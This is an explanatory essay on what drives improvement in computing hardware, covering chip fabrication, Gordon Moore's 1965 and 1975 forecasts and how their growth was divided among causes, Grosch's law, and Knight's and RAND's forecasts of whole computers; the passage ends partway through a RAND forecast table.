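# What Drives Improvement in Computing Hardware, and How Forecasters Have Weighed the Causes

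## What counts as hardware improvement and how a gain is divided among its causes

Computing hardware is the physical equipment, chiefly silicon chips, that stores and processes information. In *Exponential Laws of Computing Growth*, Denning and Lewis (2017) estimate that the world's fastest computers became about a trillion times faster between 1965 and 2015. That is equivalent to doubling in speed about every 1.3 years.

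Engineers, economists and AI forecasters have credited gains of this kind to smaller transistors, bigger chips, better design, growing markets, rivalry between firms and research spending. Any such cause is a driver of hardware improvement. The weight forecasters give each driver shapes their expectations. One who credits shrinking transistors will expect progress to slow when transistors stop shrinking, while one who credits demand will expect progress for as long as buyers keep paying.

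### How a chip is made

Chipmakers start from a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon that is usually 300 millimetres across. Li (2023), in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, describes the process for ASML, which builds the machines that print chip patterns. The factory deposits thin films of material on the wafer and covers them with photoresist, a coating that reacts to light. A lithography machine shines ultraviolet light through a blueprint of the circuit, and its lenses or mirrors shrink the image onto the resist. Developing the wafer washes away part of the resist and leaves a pattern of open channels. The factory then bombards parts of the pattern with ions to change how the silicon conducts electricity, creating transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. It repeats this cycle for dozens of layers. Finally, a diamond saw cuts the wafer into rectangular dies,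 each carrying one chip's circuits.

Feature size is the width of the smallest lines that a lithography machine can print. Finer lines fit more transistors into the same area. A process is a generation of manufacturing technology. Its name used to give a measured length, such as 45 nanometres, but according to Intel's *Explaining Common Chip Terms*, current names reflect each generation's gain in density or performance more than a measured length.

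Even a tiny imperfection can make a die unusable (Cafiero 2025, *Chip fabrication*). The share of dies that work is the yield. Suppose 20 defects fall at random on a wafer and each ruins the die it lands on. A maker who cuts the wafer into 100 dies gets about 82 good ones, a yield of 82 per cent. With 50 dies of twice the area, only about 33 are good, a yield of 67 per cent. Defects therefore limit how far makers can enlarge dies to hold more transistors, and a cleaner factory is an advance even if the features on the chip get no smaller.

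### Four measures that forecasters confuse

Gordon Moore's 1965 forecast was about the number of components per chip, and "Moore's law" properly means the regular doubling of that number. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, Tuomi traced how later writers applied the term to the processing power of a chip, then to computing power in general, then to the price of computing power. They usually gave a doubling time of 18 months, a figure Moore disowned.

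Each extension needs an extra assumption. More components make a chip faster only if its designers find useful work for them. For some decades smaller transistors could also switch faster without giving off more heat per unit of area (Dennard scaling), but clock speeds levelled off in the early 2000s while component counts kept rising. Clock speed is also a poor measure of how much work a chip does. Tuomi notes that Intel's 8088 needed about 12 clock cycles for an average instruction, whereas later designs complete several instructions per cycle.

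Speed, meaning operations per second, also depends on the number format, or how many bits represent each number. Using fewer bits allows more operations per second but lowers precision. In the data from *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), which include 18 top-performing chips from Nvidia, the dominant seller of AI hardware, the fastest chip performs about 6,400 times as many 16-bit operations per second as the slowest. For 64-bit numbers, on a smaller sample of 12 chips, the ratio is only about 130. A forecaster could report either ratio as progress in speed.

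Price-performance, or speed per dollar, also accounts for what buyers pay. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, compared two Nvidia chips on a measure that multiplies operations by their bit width, so that a chip doesn't score higher just by using a shorter number format. The recent GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of the 2016 P100 at about 5.5 times the price in constant dollars, which makes it about 37 times better per dollar. By Epoch AI's estimates for late 2025, Google's TPU v6e chip gives about two and a half times the GB300's performance per dollar, but part of that gap is profit, because Google pays its suppliers something near production cost while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin.

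Speed per watt matters most where electricity is the constraint, as in a phone running on its battery or a data centre with a fixed power supply. In leading AI chips it improves by 40 per cent a year (Rahman 2024, *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*). Raw speed in 16-bit arithmetic has grown by 36 per cent a year (Rahman, *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*). Price-performance rose by 49 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, on Epoch AI's figures. These similar rates come from different samples. Epoch AI's price series weights each chip by sales, and it was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to a new generation.

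These measures differ from the world's total computing power. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, far faster than price-performance. Most of the difference comes from buyers spending more.

### Dividing a gain that multiplies

Suppose a new chip holds eight times as many transistors as an old one. Each transistor takes up a quarter of the area, a factor of 4, and the die has twice the area, a factor of 2. Since 4 × 2 = 8, the two changes explain the whole gain. How much of the gain should be credited to each?

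The raw multiples can't be used to divide the gain, because they add up to 6 and the gain is 8. Counting the extra transistors doesn't work either, because the result depends on the order of events. If the maker shrinks the transistors first, the count goes from 1 to 4, and the larger die then raises it from 4 to 8. The die has added 4 of the 7 new units, or 57 per cent. If the maker enlarges the die first, the count goes from 1 to 2, and shrinking the transistors then raises it from 2 to 8. In that case the same die has added 1 of the 7 units, or 14 per cent.

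Logarithms remove the problem because they turn multiplication into addition. A factor's log share is the logarithm of its multiple divided by the logarithm of the whole gain:

log share = log(factor's multiple) ÷ log(total multiple)

The smaller transistors' share of the eightfold gain is log 4 ÷ log 8, or two-thirds, and the larger die's share is log 2 ÷ log 8, or one-third. In other words, the gain is three doublings, two from the transistors and one from the die. The shares are the same whichever change came first.

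A factor's log share of a gain can exceed 100 per cent when another factor reduces the gain. In Epoch AI's comparison of the P100 and the GB300, higher speed contributed about 147 per cent of the gain in price-performance, and the higher price offset 47 per cent.

A fall in cost is harder to divide among its causes, because a product's cost is usually a sum of parts. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, set out a method for solar panels that they meant for other technologies as well. For each part of the cost, they calculate a representative value by dividing the change in that part by the change in its natural logarithm. Silicon cost fell from $10.88 to $0.56 per watt between 1980 and 2001, which gives a representative value of $3.48. Over the same years, panel efficiency, the share of sunlight converted to electricity,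 rose from 8 to 13 per cent, and the natural logarithm of 13/8 is 0.49. Multiplying the two gives about $1.69, which is the amount of the fall in silicon cost attributed to better efficiency. Adding the results for the other parts brings efficiency's contribution to $5.96 of a total fall of $24.99, or 24 per cent. With this choice of representative value, the contributions of all the variables add up exactly to the total fall.

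### Proximate and underlying causes

The drivers of hardware improvement fall into three kinds. Technical drivers concern how firms design and make chips, and include finer lines, larger dies, higher yield and better circuits. Economic drivers are demand, spending and prices. Organisational drivers include competition, division of labour between firms, and joint planning.

Planning is the most disputed of these causes. Mollick (2006) describes, and doubts, a popular account in which firms took predictions from Moore's law as production goals and so made the predictions come true. Denning and Lewis think this explanation is too weak. They observe that wishing will not produce a car that travels 1,600 miles on a gallon, and that chips differ from cars because they consist of vast numbers of identical parts that engineers can shrink. Tuomi goes further and denies that Moore's law drove the industry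 at all.

Technical drivers are mostly proximate causes, changes an engineer can find in the product or the factory. Economic and organisational drivers are mostly underlying causes, the reasons people made those changes. Finer lines are a proximate cause of a denser chip, and the money that paid for them is an underlying cause. Kavlak and colleagues draw the same distinction between "low-level" and "high-level" mechanisms. They write that if factory workers learn through practice to spoil fewer panels, it is correct to say both that yield rose and that learning-by-doing cut costs.

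So each level has its own 100 per cent. The invented eightfold chip can illustrate this, if one supposes that research spending and production experience were the only underlying causes:

| | Research spending | Production experience | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller transistors | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| Larger die | 10% | 23% | 33% |
| Total | 60% | 40% | 100% |

"Transistors, 67 per cent" and "research, 60 per cent" can both be true, because research is one of the causes of better transistors and the two shares can overlap. In the solar study, efficiency, wafer area and silicon usage together account for 48 per cent of the fall in cost from 1980 to 2012, and Kavlak and colleagues assign all three to research and development. Two forecasters, one citing transistors and the other citing research budgets, may therefore agree entirely about the past. Their forecasts will differ if only one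 of them thinks more spending can keep making transistors smaller.

### Three ways of assigning weights

The most direct method is to split a past gain into factors, as above. Its weakness is the residual, the part that no listed factor explains. When Moore broke down his own trend in 1975, larger dies and finer lines left a hundredfold gain unexplained, which he attributed to "circuit and device cleverness". Kavlak and colleagues also have a residual, of minus 4 per cent, which they call difficult to interpret. The choice of factors can matter even more than the residual. In an earlier study of solar panels, Gregory Nemet attributed 46 per cent of the cost decline to larger factories, while Kavlak and colleagues attribute 8 per cent to them for the same period. Nemet assumed that all costs fall as factories grow, and Kavlak and colleagues assumed that only non-material costs do.

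Another method estimates how strongly output responds to an input, such as research spending or cumulative production. The best-known case is the experience curve, or Wright's law, under which unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Inputs tend to rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested forecasting rules on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law did best, closely followed by a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time.

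Devendra Sahal explained this algebraically. Suppose cost falls with time as e^(−mt) while cumulative production grows as e^(gt). Eliminating t leaves cost proportional to cumulative production raised to the power −m/g, which is Wright's law. When production grows steadily, the two rules therefore fit the same data equally well, but they make very different predictions about what would happen if production stalled. Nagy and colleagues also tried a formula that combined both effects, which fitted past data well but forecast badly.

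Historical events sometimes make it possible to separate the causes of improvement. In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) studied American military production in the Second World War, when military needs set demand and output did not simply rise over time. They found that production experience and outside technical progress both mattered, in roughly similar proportions. This is good evidence for wartime goods, but the estimate may not apply to chips, which have had no comparable episode of that size.

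The remaining method is expert judgement, which the other two often rely on implicitly. Kavlak and colleagues, for example, had to decide that yield improved mainly through practice on the factory floor, though they allowed that research may have played a part. They tested other assignments and found the ranking of the underlying causes robust. Such tests are about the best check available, because nobody can rerun history without the research or the customers to see how much improvement would have been lost.

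The missing counterfactual matters a great deal if Denning and Lewis are right about how growth continues. They argue that chips, complete computer systems and the community of users must all grow exponentially, or the slowest will hold back the rest. At the system level, adding processors can never make a program more than ten times faster if a tenth of its work must run in sequence. At the user level, the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, so the market must keep growing to pay for the next one. On this view, most of the gain would disappear if either finer lines or growing sales were missing, so most of it could be attributed to each.

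Tuomi gives users a much smaller role in the same industry. He argues that for three decades chip technology advanced largely without regard to what end users needed, and that supply set the pace. The two accounts are partly compatible, since customers can pay for each new generation of chips without having asked for it.

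## Gordon Moore's forecasts of 1965 and 1975

Gordon Moore was running the research laboratory of Fairchild Semiconductor, a California chipmaker, when *Electronics* magazine asked him to predict the next ten years of the chip business. Integrated circuits, which put several components on one piece of silicon, were then only a few years old. The armed forces bought most of them, and commercial customers could usually build the same circuits more cheaply from separate parts. In *Moore's Law at 40* (2006), Moore recalled that his main message was that integration would become the cheap way to make electronics. He used the number of components on a chip to support that claim.

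### The cheapest number of components

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, started from how the cost per component changes as a chip carries more of them. Making and packaging a simple chip costs about the same whether it carries five components or ten, so each extra component lowers the cost per component. But each one also adds a chance of failure, and past a certain number, makers throw away so many chips that the cost per working component rises again.

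The cost of a chip can rise very steeply with its area. Hoff (2016), in *Notes on Moore's Law*, describes yield charts that Moore showed him at Intel in 1968. A wafer with room for 200 chips and a yield of 10 per cent gives 20 good chips. If the maker doubles the area of each chip, fewer than 100 fit and the yield falls to about 1 per cent. The wafer then gives about one good chip, which has twice the circuitry but costs more than twenty times as much.

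An invented example shows how the number of components per chip that gives the lowest cost per component can change. Suppose a chip costs $1 to make, however many components it carries, and the maker discards every chip with a bad component.

| Components on the chip | Cost per good component if 2% are bad | Cost per good component if 1% are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.2 cents | 11.1 cents |
| 50 | 5.5 cents | 3.3 cents |
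| 100 | 7.5 cents | 2.7 cents |
| 200 | 28.4 cents | 3.7 cents |

When 2 per cent of components are defective, the cost per component is lowest on a chip with about 50 components. Halving the defect rate to 1 per cent raises that number to about 100 and halves the cost per component. In this simplified picture, predicting that the number will double every year amounts to predicting that makers will halve the defect rate every year.

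Moore estimated in 1965 that the cost per component was lowest on chips with about 50 components. He expected that number to reach 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much. He observed that the number had roughly doubled every year, and he saw no reason for that to stop within ten years. He forecast 65,000 components for 1975, close to the 65,536 that result from sixteen doublings of a single transistor in 1959.

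Moore had only five data points. EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices* identifies the devices behind them, drawing on work by David Laws of the Computer History Museum. The first was a single transistor from 1959, and the rest were Fairchild chips with 7, 18, 34 and 58 components, for the years 1962 to 1965. Doubling every year from 1959 would have given 8, 16, 32 and 64.

Tuomi noticed that Moore had combined two arguments, one from cost curves and one from actual chips, which give different forecasts for 1975. On the cost curves, the number of components per chip that minimises cost per component rises 20-fold in five years, from 50 to 1,000, and another 20-fold rise would bring it to 20,000 by 1975. Moore got 65,000 by counting the components on real chips and assuming that those chips were near the minimum-cost point. He defended this assumption in *Lithography and the Future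 of Moore’s Law* (Moore 1995), arguing that costs rise so fast beyond the minimum that the most complex chip on sale can't be much more complex than the one at the minimum. He didn't claim much precision for the forecast, and later said he had "blindly extrapolated" the trend, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s foundation stone* (2015).

### What the 1965 argument gave weight to

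Moore checked that a chip with 65,000 components was physically possible. With the manufacturing tolerances of 1965, makers could place transistors two thousandths of an inch apart, or 250,000 to the square inch. The chip would therefore need about a quarter of a square inch, roughly a third of a one-inch wafer. Moore concluded that existing optical printing was good enough. He also thought makers could raise yields as high as was worth paying for through engineering effort, without new science.

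Moore gave finer lines no weight in his 1965 forecast. He based nearly all of it on improving yield, which depended on whether manufacturers had a reason to pay for it. At the time they had none, because packaging cost so much more than the silicon inside. Moore spent a few sentences on when it would make economic sense to build such large circuits, given the cost of designing them. He suggested that manufacturers could spread the design cost over many identical chips or find more flexible ways to design.

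Moore remembered critics of his yield argument pointing out that makers got only 10 to 20 per cent of their transistors to work, so a circuit of eight transistors would have a yield of 0.2 to the eighth power, or about three in a million. This calculation assumes that neighbouring transistors fail independently. Moore could already answer in 1965 that makers were getting about the same yields from ordinary integrated circuits as from individual devices.

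Moore's 1965 forecast of component counts was close. He had predicted ten doublings by 1975, and the most complex chip on his 1975 chart had about 32,000 components, which is nine. But a large share of the growth came from narrower lines, a cause to which he had given no weight. Makers cut line widths from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975, and their chips were much smaller than the quarter of a square inch in his forecast. Even for 1980, Moore's trend line pointed to a die of only about 0.09 square inches.

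Demand was harder to forecast than technology. Moore describes a 1964 panel at which one executive predicted that the industry would make 750 million logic gates (small circuits that perform one logical step) a year within about a decade. Another predicted that a wafer would hold 250,000 gates, and a third that a finished wafer would cost $10. Together, these forecasts imply that the whole industry would need 3,000 wafers a year, at a total cost of $30,000. At the time, Moore thought the demand forecast was perceptive and the forecast of 250,000 gates per wafer was ridiculous. The industry did reach 250,000 gates per wafer, and the $10 forecast was about right per unit of area after inflation, but the demand forecast was far too low.

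### Dividing up sixteen years of growth

By 1975 Moore was at Intel, which he had co-founded in 1968. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) examined the sources of growth in components per chip by comparing the first planar transistor of 1959 with a new memory chip that stored 16,384 bits. Chip area had grown about 20-fold. Lines and the gaps between them had also narrowed, and because density rises with the square of that improvement, he estimated the gain from finer dimensions at about 32-fold. Together, these two gains accounted for a 640-fold increase. Annual doubling since 1959 would have produced an increase of about 65,000-fold, which left a remaining factor of about 100.

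Moore credited the remainder to advances in circuits and devices. On early chips, much of the surface was taken up by wiring and by isolation, the barriers that stop neighbouring components from interfering with each other. Designers had eliminated much of this area and had learned to draw components at close to the smallest size the process allowed. Moore also mentioned the arrival of MOS circuits, which pack more tightly than the older bipolar kind.

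The number of components per chip doubled about 16 times. Larger dies accounted for 4.3 of those doublings (27 per cent), finer lines for 5 (31 per cent), and cleverness in device and circuit design for 6.6 (42 per cent).

Because defects limit the size of dies, the gain from larger dies reflects cleaner manufacturing. In the early process, workers pressed the mask against the wafer, and Hoff explains that the mask picked up specks of photoresist and printed them as defects on the next wafers. Projecting the pattern through a lens avoided this contact. Makers also sealed the production rooms, filtered the air and dressed the staff in lint-free clothing.

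Cleverness, the largest factor, is a residual, so it contains any error in the other figures. The total that Moore divided among the factors was also doubtful. Tuomi pointed out that the 1975 chip sits at about 32,000 components on Moore's chart, while his calculation uses about 64,000, the number that annual doubling required. Moore later confirmed that his count for this chip was 32,000, at two components for each bit stored. Intel's *Moore's Law graph*, a page of company history, lists a 1975 memory chip at 65,536 transistors, twice Moore's own count for the most complex chip of that year, and so finds the forecast accurate to within one per cent.

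The choice of total changes the shares:

| Factor | 64,000 components, as Moore calculated | 32,768 components, as he plotted | 16,384, counting one per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger dies (20×) | 27% | 29% | 31% |
| Finer lines (32×) | 31% | 33% | 36% |
| Cleverness (the remainder) | 42% (100×) | 38% (51×) | 33% (26×) |

Moore wrote that cleverness had mattered more than either larger area or finer lines. This is true in both versions of his own count, but if each bit is counted as a single component, finer lines contributed slightly more than cleverness. In no version did cleverness contribute more than the other two combined.

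By Moore's figures, die size and finer lines together accounted for 58 per cent of the increase, or 62 per cent on the plotted count. Moore put the share at about 60 per cent in 1995. Mollick, in his 2006 history of Moore's law, puts it at a little over two-thirds, but only the one-per-bit count comes out at two-thirds, and Moore didn't use that count.

The estimate for cleverness also depends on the starting point. When Moore fitted his trend for line widths, he left out the 1959 transistor because its designers hadn't tried to use the finest lines available. But his 16 doublings still start from that single transistor. Its narrowest line was 3 thousandths of an inch and its spacing 5, an average of about 100 micrometres, whereas the trend line implies about 28. With the real dimensions, and assuming that lines and gaps in the 1975 chip were both 5 micrometres wide, finer geometry accounts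 for a 400-fold gain and cleverness for only about 4-fold, less than 15 per cent of the 16 doublings.

That would be a strange conclusion, though, and it does not hold if the comparison starts in 1962. From the 7-component chip of that year to the 32,768 components of 1975, the count rose about 4,700-fold. At Moore's trend rates, larger dies and finer lines account for about 190-fold of that, which leaves about 25-fold, or 38 per cent of the growth on a logarithmic scale, for cleverness. Most likely, the first integrated circuits wasted a lot of space that a single transistor never needed, and much of the cleverness went into recovering it. That was a real contribution, but it could not continue once the wasted space was gone.

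### Why Moore expected a slowdown

Moore thought so too. His 1975 analysis was a forecast because he asked whether each factor could continue.

Moore expected dies to keep getting larger. The defects that ruin chips have no fundamental cause, so makers could keep reducing them as long as it was profitable. He also expected lines to keep getting finer, since experiments with single devices had shown no basic problem until lines got down to about a micrometre. Narrowing them from 5 micrometres to 1 would increase density another 25-fold.

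Moore thought cleverness was close to its limit. The 1975 chip was a charge-coupled device (CCD), which stores bits as packets of electric charge and passes them along a row of electrodes. Because the individual components inside the array need no contacts, the electrodes can sit as close together as the process allows, which left almost no unused space to remove. Moore guessed that cleverness could add at most another factor of four, and he expected the doubling time to lengthen from one year to about two by the end of the decade.

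Moore rounded to reach the two-year figure. Larger dies and finer lines had given 9.3 doublings in sixteen years, or one about every 21 months. He explained that he hadn't thought the data good enough to put their share of the growth at 60 per cent, so he called it half. Halving the rate of an annual doubling gives a doubling every two years.

The date can be reconstructed as well. Cleverness had been supplying 6.6 doublings every sixteen years, so the last factor of four, or two doublings, would have lasted about five years. But Moore later gave a more practical reason for the delay. He knew that Intel had a 64-kilobit CCD memory almost ready to announce and a 256-kilobit one in development, and he expected these to keep the industry on the old curve for a while.

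The Computer History Museum's *1965* instead attributes the slower forecast to newer data that included more microprocessors, which pack components less densely than memory chips. Moore does not make this argument in the text of his 1975 talk.

### The memory chips that failed

Others besides Moore expected a lot from CCD memories. The Computer History Museum's *1977* lists them among several storage technologies that vendors announced with great fanfare in the 1970s but that failed in the market.

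Radiation was the cause. Around this time engineers found that memory chips occasionally lost bits at random, with no lasting damage. They traced the losses to alpha particles from the packaging material, which released enough charge in the silicon to erase a stored bit. CCDs are especially sensitive to this, and Moore notes that the same sensitivity makes them good image sensors for cameras. Intel used its CCDs to study the problem, which also affected DRAM, the standard computer memory. It released no more CCD memories after its first, which, according to Tuomi, it sold for only a few months.

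The chips that were supposed to sustain annual doubling never reached customers, and the slowdown began at once. Intel released its first 64-kilobit memory chip in 1979, four years after its 16-kilobit chips, so capacity doubled every two years. Annual doubling through 1980 would have put about a million components on a chip, while doubling every two years from 1975 gives about 185,000.

Moore (1979), in *Are We Really Ready for VLSI2?*, still placed the change of slope at "about the present time", roughly four years after it happened. In 2006 he summed up the mistake by saying that he had known too much.

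Moore got the slope right, but his evidence for it was poor. His inference that cleverness was exhausted rested on a design that then disappeared. The industry went back to DRAMs, which have contacts and gaps and so presumably had some room left for improvement. On those grounds, one might have expected annual doubling to last a little longer.

Moore's claim about the causes can be tested separately, however. If larger dies and finer lines were the only remaining sources of growth, complexity after 1975 should have grown at the combined rate of those two trends, doubling every 21 months. In 1995 Moore looked back over the previous twenty years and found that it had grown at very nearly that rate. Line widths had stayed almost exactly on their old trend, and die sizes had grown a little more slowly than before.

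Moore expected 64-megabit DRAMs to go on sale in 1995 or soon after. Each has about 67 million transistors, which is 11 doublings from the 32,768 components of 1975, or 12 if one also counts the capacitors, as Moore's earlier method would. The two trends together predict 11.7 doublings, which falls between these counts. That leaves almost nothing for cleverness to explain in memory chips over two decades, and it supports Moore's diagnosis better than the CCD did. He regretted not having drawn the 21-month line in 1975, since his own calculation had pointed to it. Microprocessors have a less regular layout, and later measurements of their density need separate treatment.

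### Which chips went on the chart

Moore's 1975 chart has points up to 1965 and a cluster from about 1968 onwards, but none between. As Tuomi points out, the 1965 forecast was about the chip with the cheapest components, while the 1975 forecast followed the most complex chips on sale. Moore later described the curve as an envelope and called it the "Moore's Law" limit. Most chips fell well below it, and few of the products Intel introduced in 1977 and 1978 came close.

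This is a fair way to chart what factories can do, but it makes the trend look smoother and more general than it was. Mollick argues that chips from the missing years would have fallen below the line, although he couldn't find exact counts for them. However, EEJournal describes two Fairchild chips from those years that were close to the line. One from 1966 had 125 components and one from 1967 had about 264, while annual doubling from 1959 gives 128 and 256. The 1967 count was estimated by eye from a photograph, and that chip was a gate array, a block of standard gates for customers to wire up as they chose, so it isn't a typical product. But it does suggest that manufacturing hadn't fallen behind.

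That fits Moore's own explanation for the gap, which was that the industry didn't know what to make. Engineers tried to divide computers into large blocks, one to a chip, but the blocks needed more connecting leads than packages could provide, and each block tended to be unique. Moore recalled discussing how to design and manufacture several hundred new types of part every week, in volumes of 10 to 100 each, which were too small for anyone to recover the cost of design.

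Pocket calculators and memory chips ended the crisis. Calculators needed only about four chips each and sold in large numbers. Memory is useful in any quantity, and every computer needs it. The microprocessor later spread the cost of one design across many uses because customers could program it themselves. Noyce, Intel's other founder, described it in *Large-scale integration* (Noyce 1977) as the industry's way of making its advances available for computing and control.

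For several years, the limit on commercial chips was demand for complexity, which the 1975 decomposition does not include. In 1979 Moore thought this limit was returning. He estimated that the effort to define, design and lay out a complex chip was doubling every two and two-thirds years. If the cost of a person's time rose by 10 per cent a year, design cost would double every two years, as fast as the number of components. Design cost per component would then stop falling. The cost of manufacturing a chip, however, stayed about the same regardless of its complexity.

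Most of this context was lost as the law became famous. Mollick traces the popular version largely to two articles that Noyce wrote in 1977 for *Science* and *Scientific American*. Noyce reused Moore's charts without updating them, but he changed a label. Moore's chart had shown the component count of "complex integrated circuits", while the version in *Science* showed circuit complexity against the time of introduction, as if the points represented chips in general. Readers could not tell that Moore had picked the chips, or why some years had none. Mollick concedes that his case for Noyce's influence is circumstantial, though other writers copied the charts widely.

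In Mollick's account, Moore's law is several laws that replaced one another. The 1965 version was an economic argument about when integrated circuits would become cheaper than separate components. By 1975 that argument was no longer needed, and Moore explained the trend by technical factors instead. From the late 1970s people took the law to be about DRAMs, and later about microprocessors as well. Each version kept the credibility of the one before. Mollick attributes the steadier pace of the later period mainly to competition from Japan, which the section on memory chips covers.

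He also reports that Moore didn't think anyone was planning their business around the 1975 forecast. Hoff, though, recalls using Moore's trend at Intel when he worked out how complex a processor the company could make for a Japanese calculator firm. He set a target of about 2,000 transistors, and the processor became the 4004, Intel's first. For the 8008, specified about half a year later, he and his colleagues allowed roughly 50 per cent more transistors, compared with the 41 per cent that annual doubling would have allowed.

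### From cleverness to money

By 1995 Moore was mainly worried about cost. He recalled that a typical piece of production equipment cost about $12,000 in 1968, and he expected the price to reach $12 million within a couple of years. A machine still handled about as many wafers per hour, but the wafers had grown from two inches across to eight, which gave them 16 times the area. After a thousandfold rise in price, equipment would therefore cost about 60 times more for each unit of silicon processed. He also expected construction to start on a $3 billion factory by 1998.

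The industry had paid for technical progress by growing, and Moore doubted that this could continue. Chip sales were about 0.1 per cent of world output in 1986. On the same growth path they would reach 1 per cent by about 2005 and 10 per cent by about 2025, and he said he would be surprised if they went much above 1 per cent. He concluded that financial limits would increasingly set the pace of technical progress. Makers had also used up most of the savings available from improving yields and keeping equipment busier, which he compared to the earlier loss of gains from clever circuit and device design.

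By 1997 Moore was less worried. In *Gordon E. Moore*, a Scientific American interview from that year, he said that the rising cost of factories hadn't been the barrier people expected and that there seemed to be no shortage of capital. He thought demand had repeatedly rescued the industry, because whenever memory makers cut prices, buyers eventually put more memory into their machines.

The pace of miniaturisation didn't slow in those years either. Moore reported in 2006 that the industry had moved from a new manufacturing generation every three years to one every two, as firms tried to get ahead of a trend they had all come to recognise. This speed-up is evidence against the 1995 forecast, at least over its first decade. It also makes the causes harder to separate, because firms were now spending more to keep to the curve that Moore had first drawn to persuade customers that chips would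 be cheap. Moore added that capital costs were still rising faster than revenue.

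## Forecasts of whole computers, 1965 to 1975

Moore counted components on chips, but computer buyers wanted to know how fast a complete machine would be and what it would cost. In the 1960s a complete machine was usually a mainframe, a large central computer whose time customers rented. Forecasters of complete machines gave weight to the size of the machine, a driver missing from Moore's charts.

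### Grosch's law

*Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (The Shape of Code, 2025) reproduces a 1953 passage by Herb Grosch, an early computing specialist. A multiplication on a desk calculator cost about four cents, while a big electronic machine did a million in an hour for $400, or 25 for a cent. Grosch proposed that the saving grows only as the square root of speed, so a machine must be 100 times as fast to do a calculation ten times as cheaply. By this rule, computing power rises with the square of a machine's cost.

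Grosch's own $400-an-hour machine did 1 million multiplications an hour, or 25 for a cent. Under his law, a machine 100 times as fast costs ten times as much, so it does 100 million multiplications an hour for $4,000, or 250 for a cent. The same $4,000 spent on ten of the smaller machines would buy only 10 million multiplications. Demand could therefore lower the cost of computing without any new technology, because customers who pooled their budgets could share a bigger machine.

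### Knight's separation of size from progress

Kenneth Knight, a business-school professor at Stanford, tested the law in two studies, published in 1966 and 1968. They covered 225 computers introduced between 1944 and 1963, and another 63 up to 1967. He estimated each machine's power from the time it needed for a typical mix of instructions, plus the time it spent waiting for input and output, and adjusted for memory size using the opinions of 43 engineers, programmers and other specialists. He measured cost by rent.

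Knight then fitted this formula:

cost = a × power^b

The constant a changes from year to year and captures technical progress. The exponent b captures economies of scale, and Grosch's law is the case b = 0.5. *The Economics of Computers* (Sharpe, 1969) collects the four exponents that Knight obtained. The last column of the table below shows what each exponent implies for a customer who doubles the rent.

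| Period and type of work | b | Doubling the rent multiplies power by |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–62, scientific | 0.519 | 3.8 |
| 1950–62, commercial | 0.459 | 4.5 |
| 1962–66, scientific | 0.322 | 8.6 |
| 1962–66, commercial | 0.404 | 5.6 |

Knight found that the computing power available for a fixed rent rose by an average of 81 per cent a year for scientific work and 87 per cent for commercial work between 1950 and 1962. The cost of a fixed amount of power fell much more slowly. Sharpe showed that if cost rises with the square root of power (b = 0.5), an 80 per cent gain in power at the same cost means that the cost of the same power is divided by √1.8, or 1.34. This is a fall of about 25 per cent a year.

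Over ten years, the first rate gives about 360 times as much power for the same rent, and the second cuts the rent for the same power to about a nineteenth. Both describe the same progress. A customer can rent the old machine's power for a nineteenth of its former price, then use the savings to rent a larger machine that cuts the cost of each operation by another factor of 19, and 19 × 19 is about 360. On a log scale, economies of scale supplied half of the 360-fold gain. Sharpe preferred to measure technical progress by the fall in cost at fixed power, because that measure leaves out scale.

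This even split may not hold. *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (The Shape of Code, 2016) refitted Knight's tables and found a much larger scale effect for scientific work, with computing power rising as cost raised to an exponent of 3.56 where Knight had 1.92. It could not account for the difference. In the refitted data for 1953 to 1961, a dollar bought 15 per cent more machine time each year at a given computing power, against 34 per cent in Sharpe's conversion. Some of this gap may arise because the periods differ slightly and Knight left out machines that lagged well behind the best of their year. Every fit shows economies of scale, but their size is uncertain.

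Even if larger computers did rent for less per unit of computing power, they may not have cost less per unit to build. Sharpe suggested that makers might have used Grosch's law to set their prices, in which case the data would fit the law whatever the machines cost to build. He concluded that price measures a computer's value to buyers fairly well and its production cost poorly. Knight had similar doubts, and also pointed out that the most powerful machines of their day, such as IBM's Stretch, gave fewer operations per dollar than smaller ones.

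Knight and James Barr then looked for the causes of the technical progress, using data on scientific performance up to mid-1963. In Sharpe's account, an equation with cost and time explained 56 per cent of the variation in power. Replacing time with the number of computer models the industry had already designed raised this to 77 per cent. Using six innovations instead, including magnetic tape and transistors, explained about as much. When Knight and Barr put everything except time into one equation, only cost, the number of past models and index registers (which let a program step through a list without rewriting its own instructions) mattered much.

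This resembles an experience curve based on the number of designs instead of units produced. The number of models a firm had already made added little to the explanation, so know-how probably spread quickly between firms. But the possible causes rose together, and Sharpe was reluctant to conclude from this test that transistors had been unimportant.

### RAND's forecasts for 1975

The RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the US Air Force, produced several forecasts of whole computers. Ware's *Future Computer Technology and Its Impact* (1966) contains one that he presented to RAND's trustees and Air Force advisers in November 1965, with trend charts by his colleague Paul Armer. Boehm's *Third-Generation Computer Trends* (1968, RAND paper P-3903) gives similar figures.

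| | Change 1955–65, per Ware | Expected by 1975, per Ware | Expected by 1975, per Boehm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 200 times faster | 200 times faster | 200 times faster |
| Cost per operation | 300 times lower | 300 times lower | 500 times lower |
| Size of processor and memory | 10 times smaller | 1,000 times smaller | 1,000 times smaller |
| Total US computing power | 400 times greater | 400 times greater (20 on a cautious view) | 1,000 times greater |

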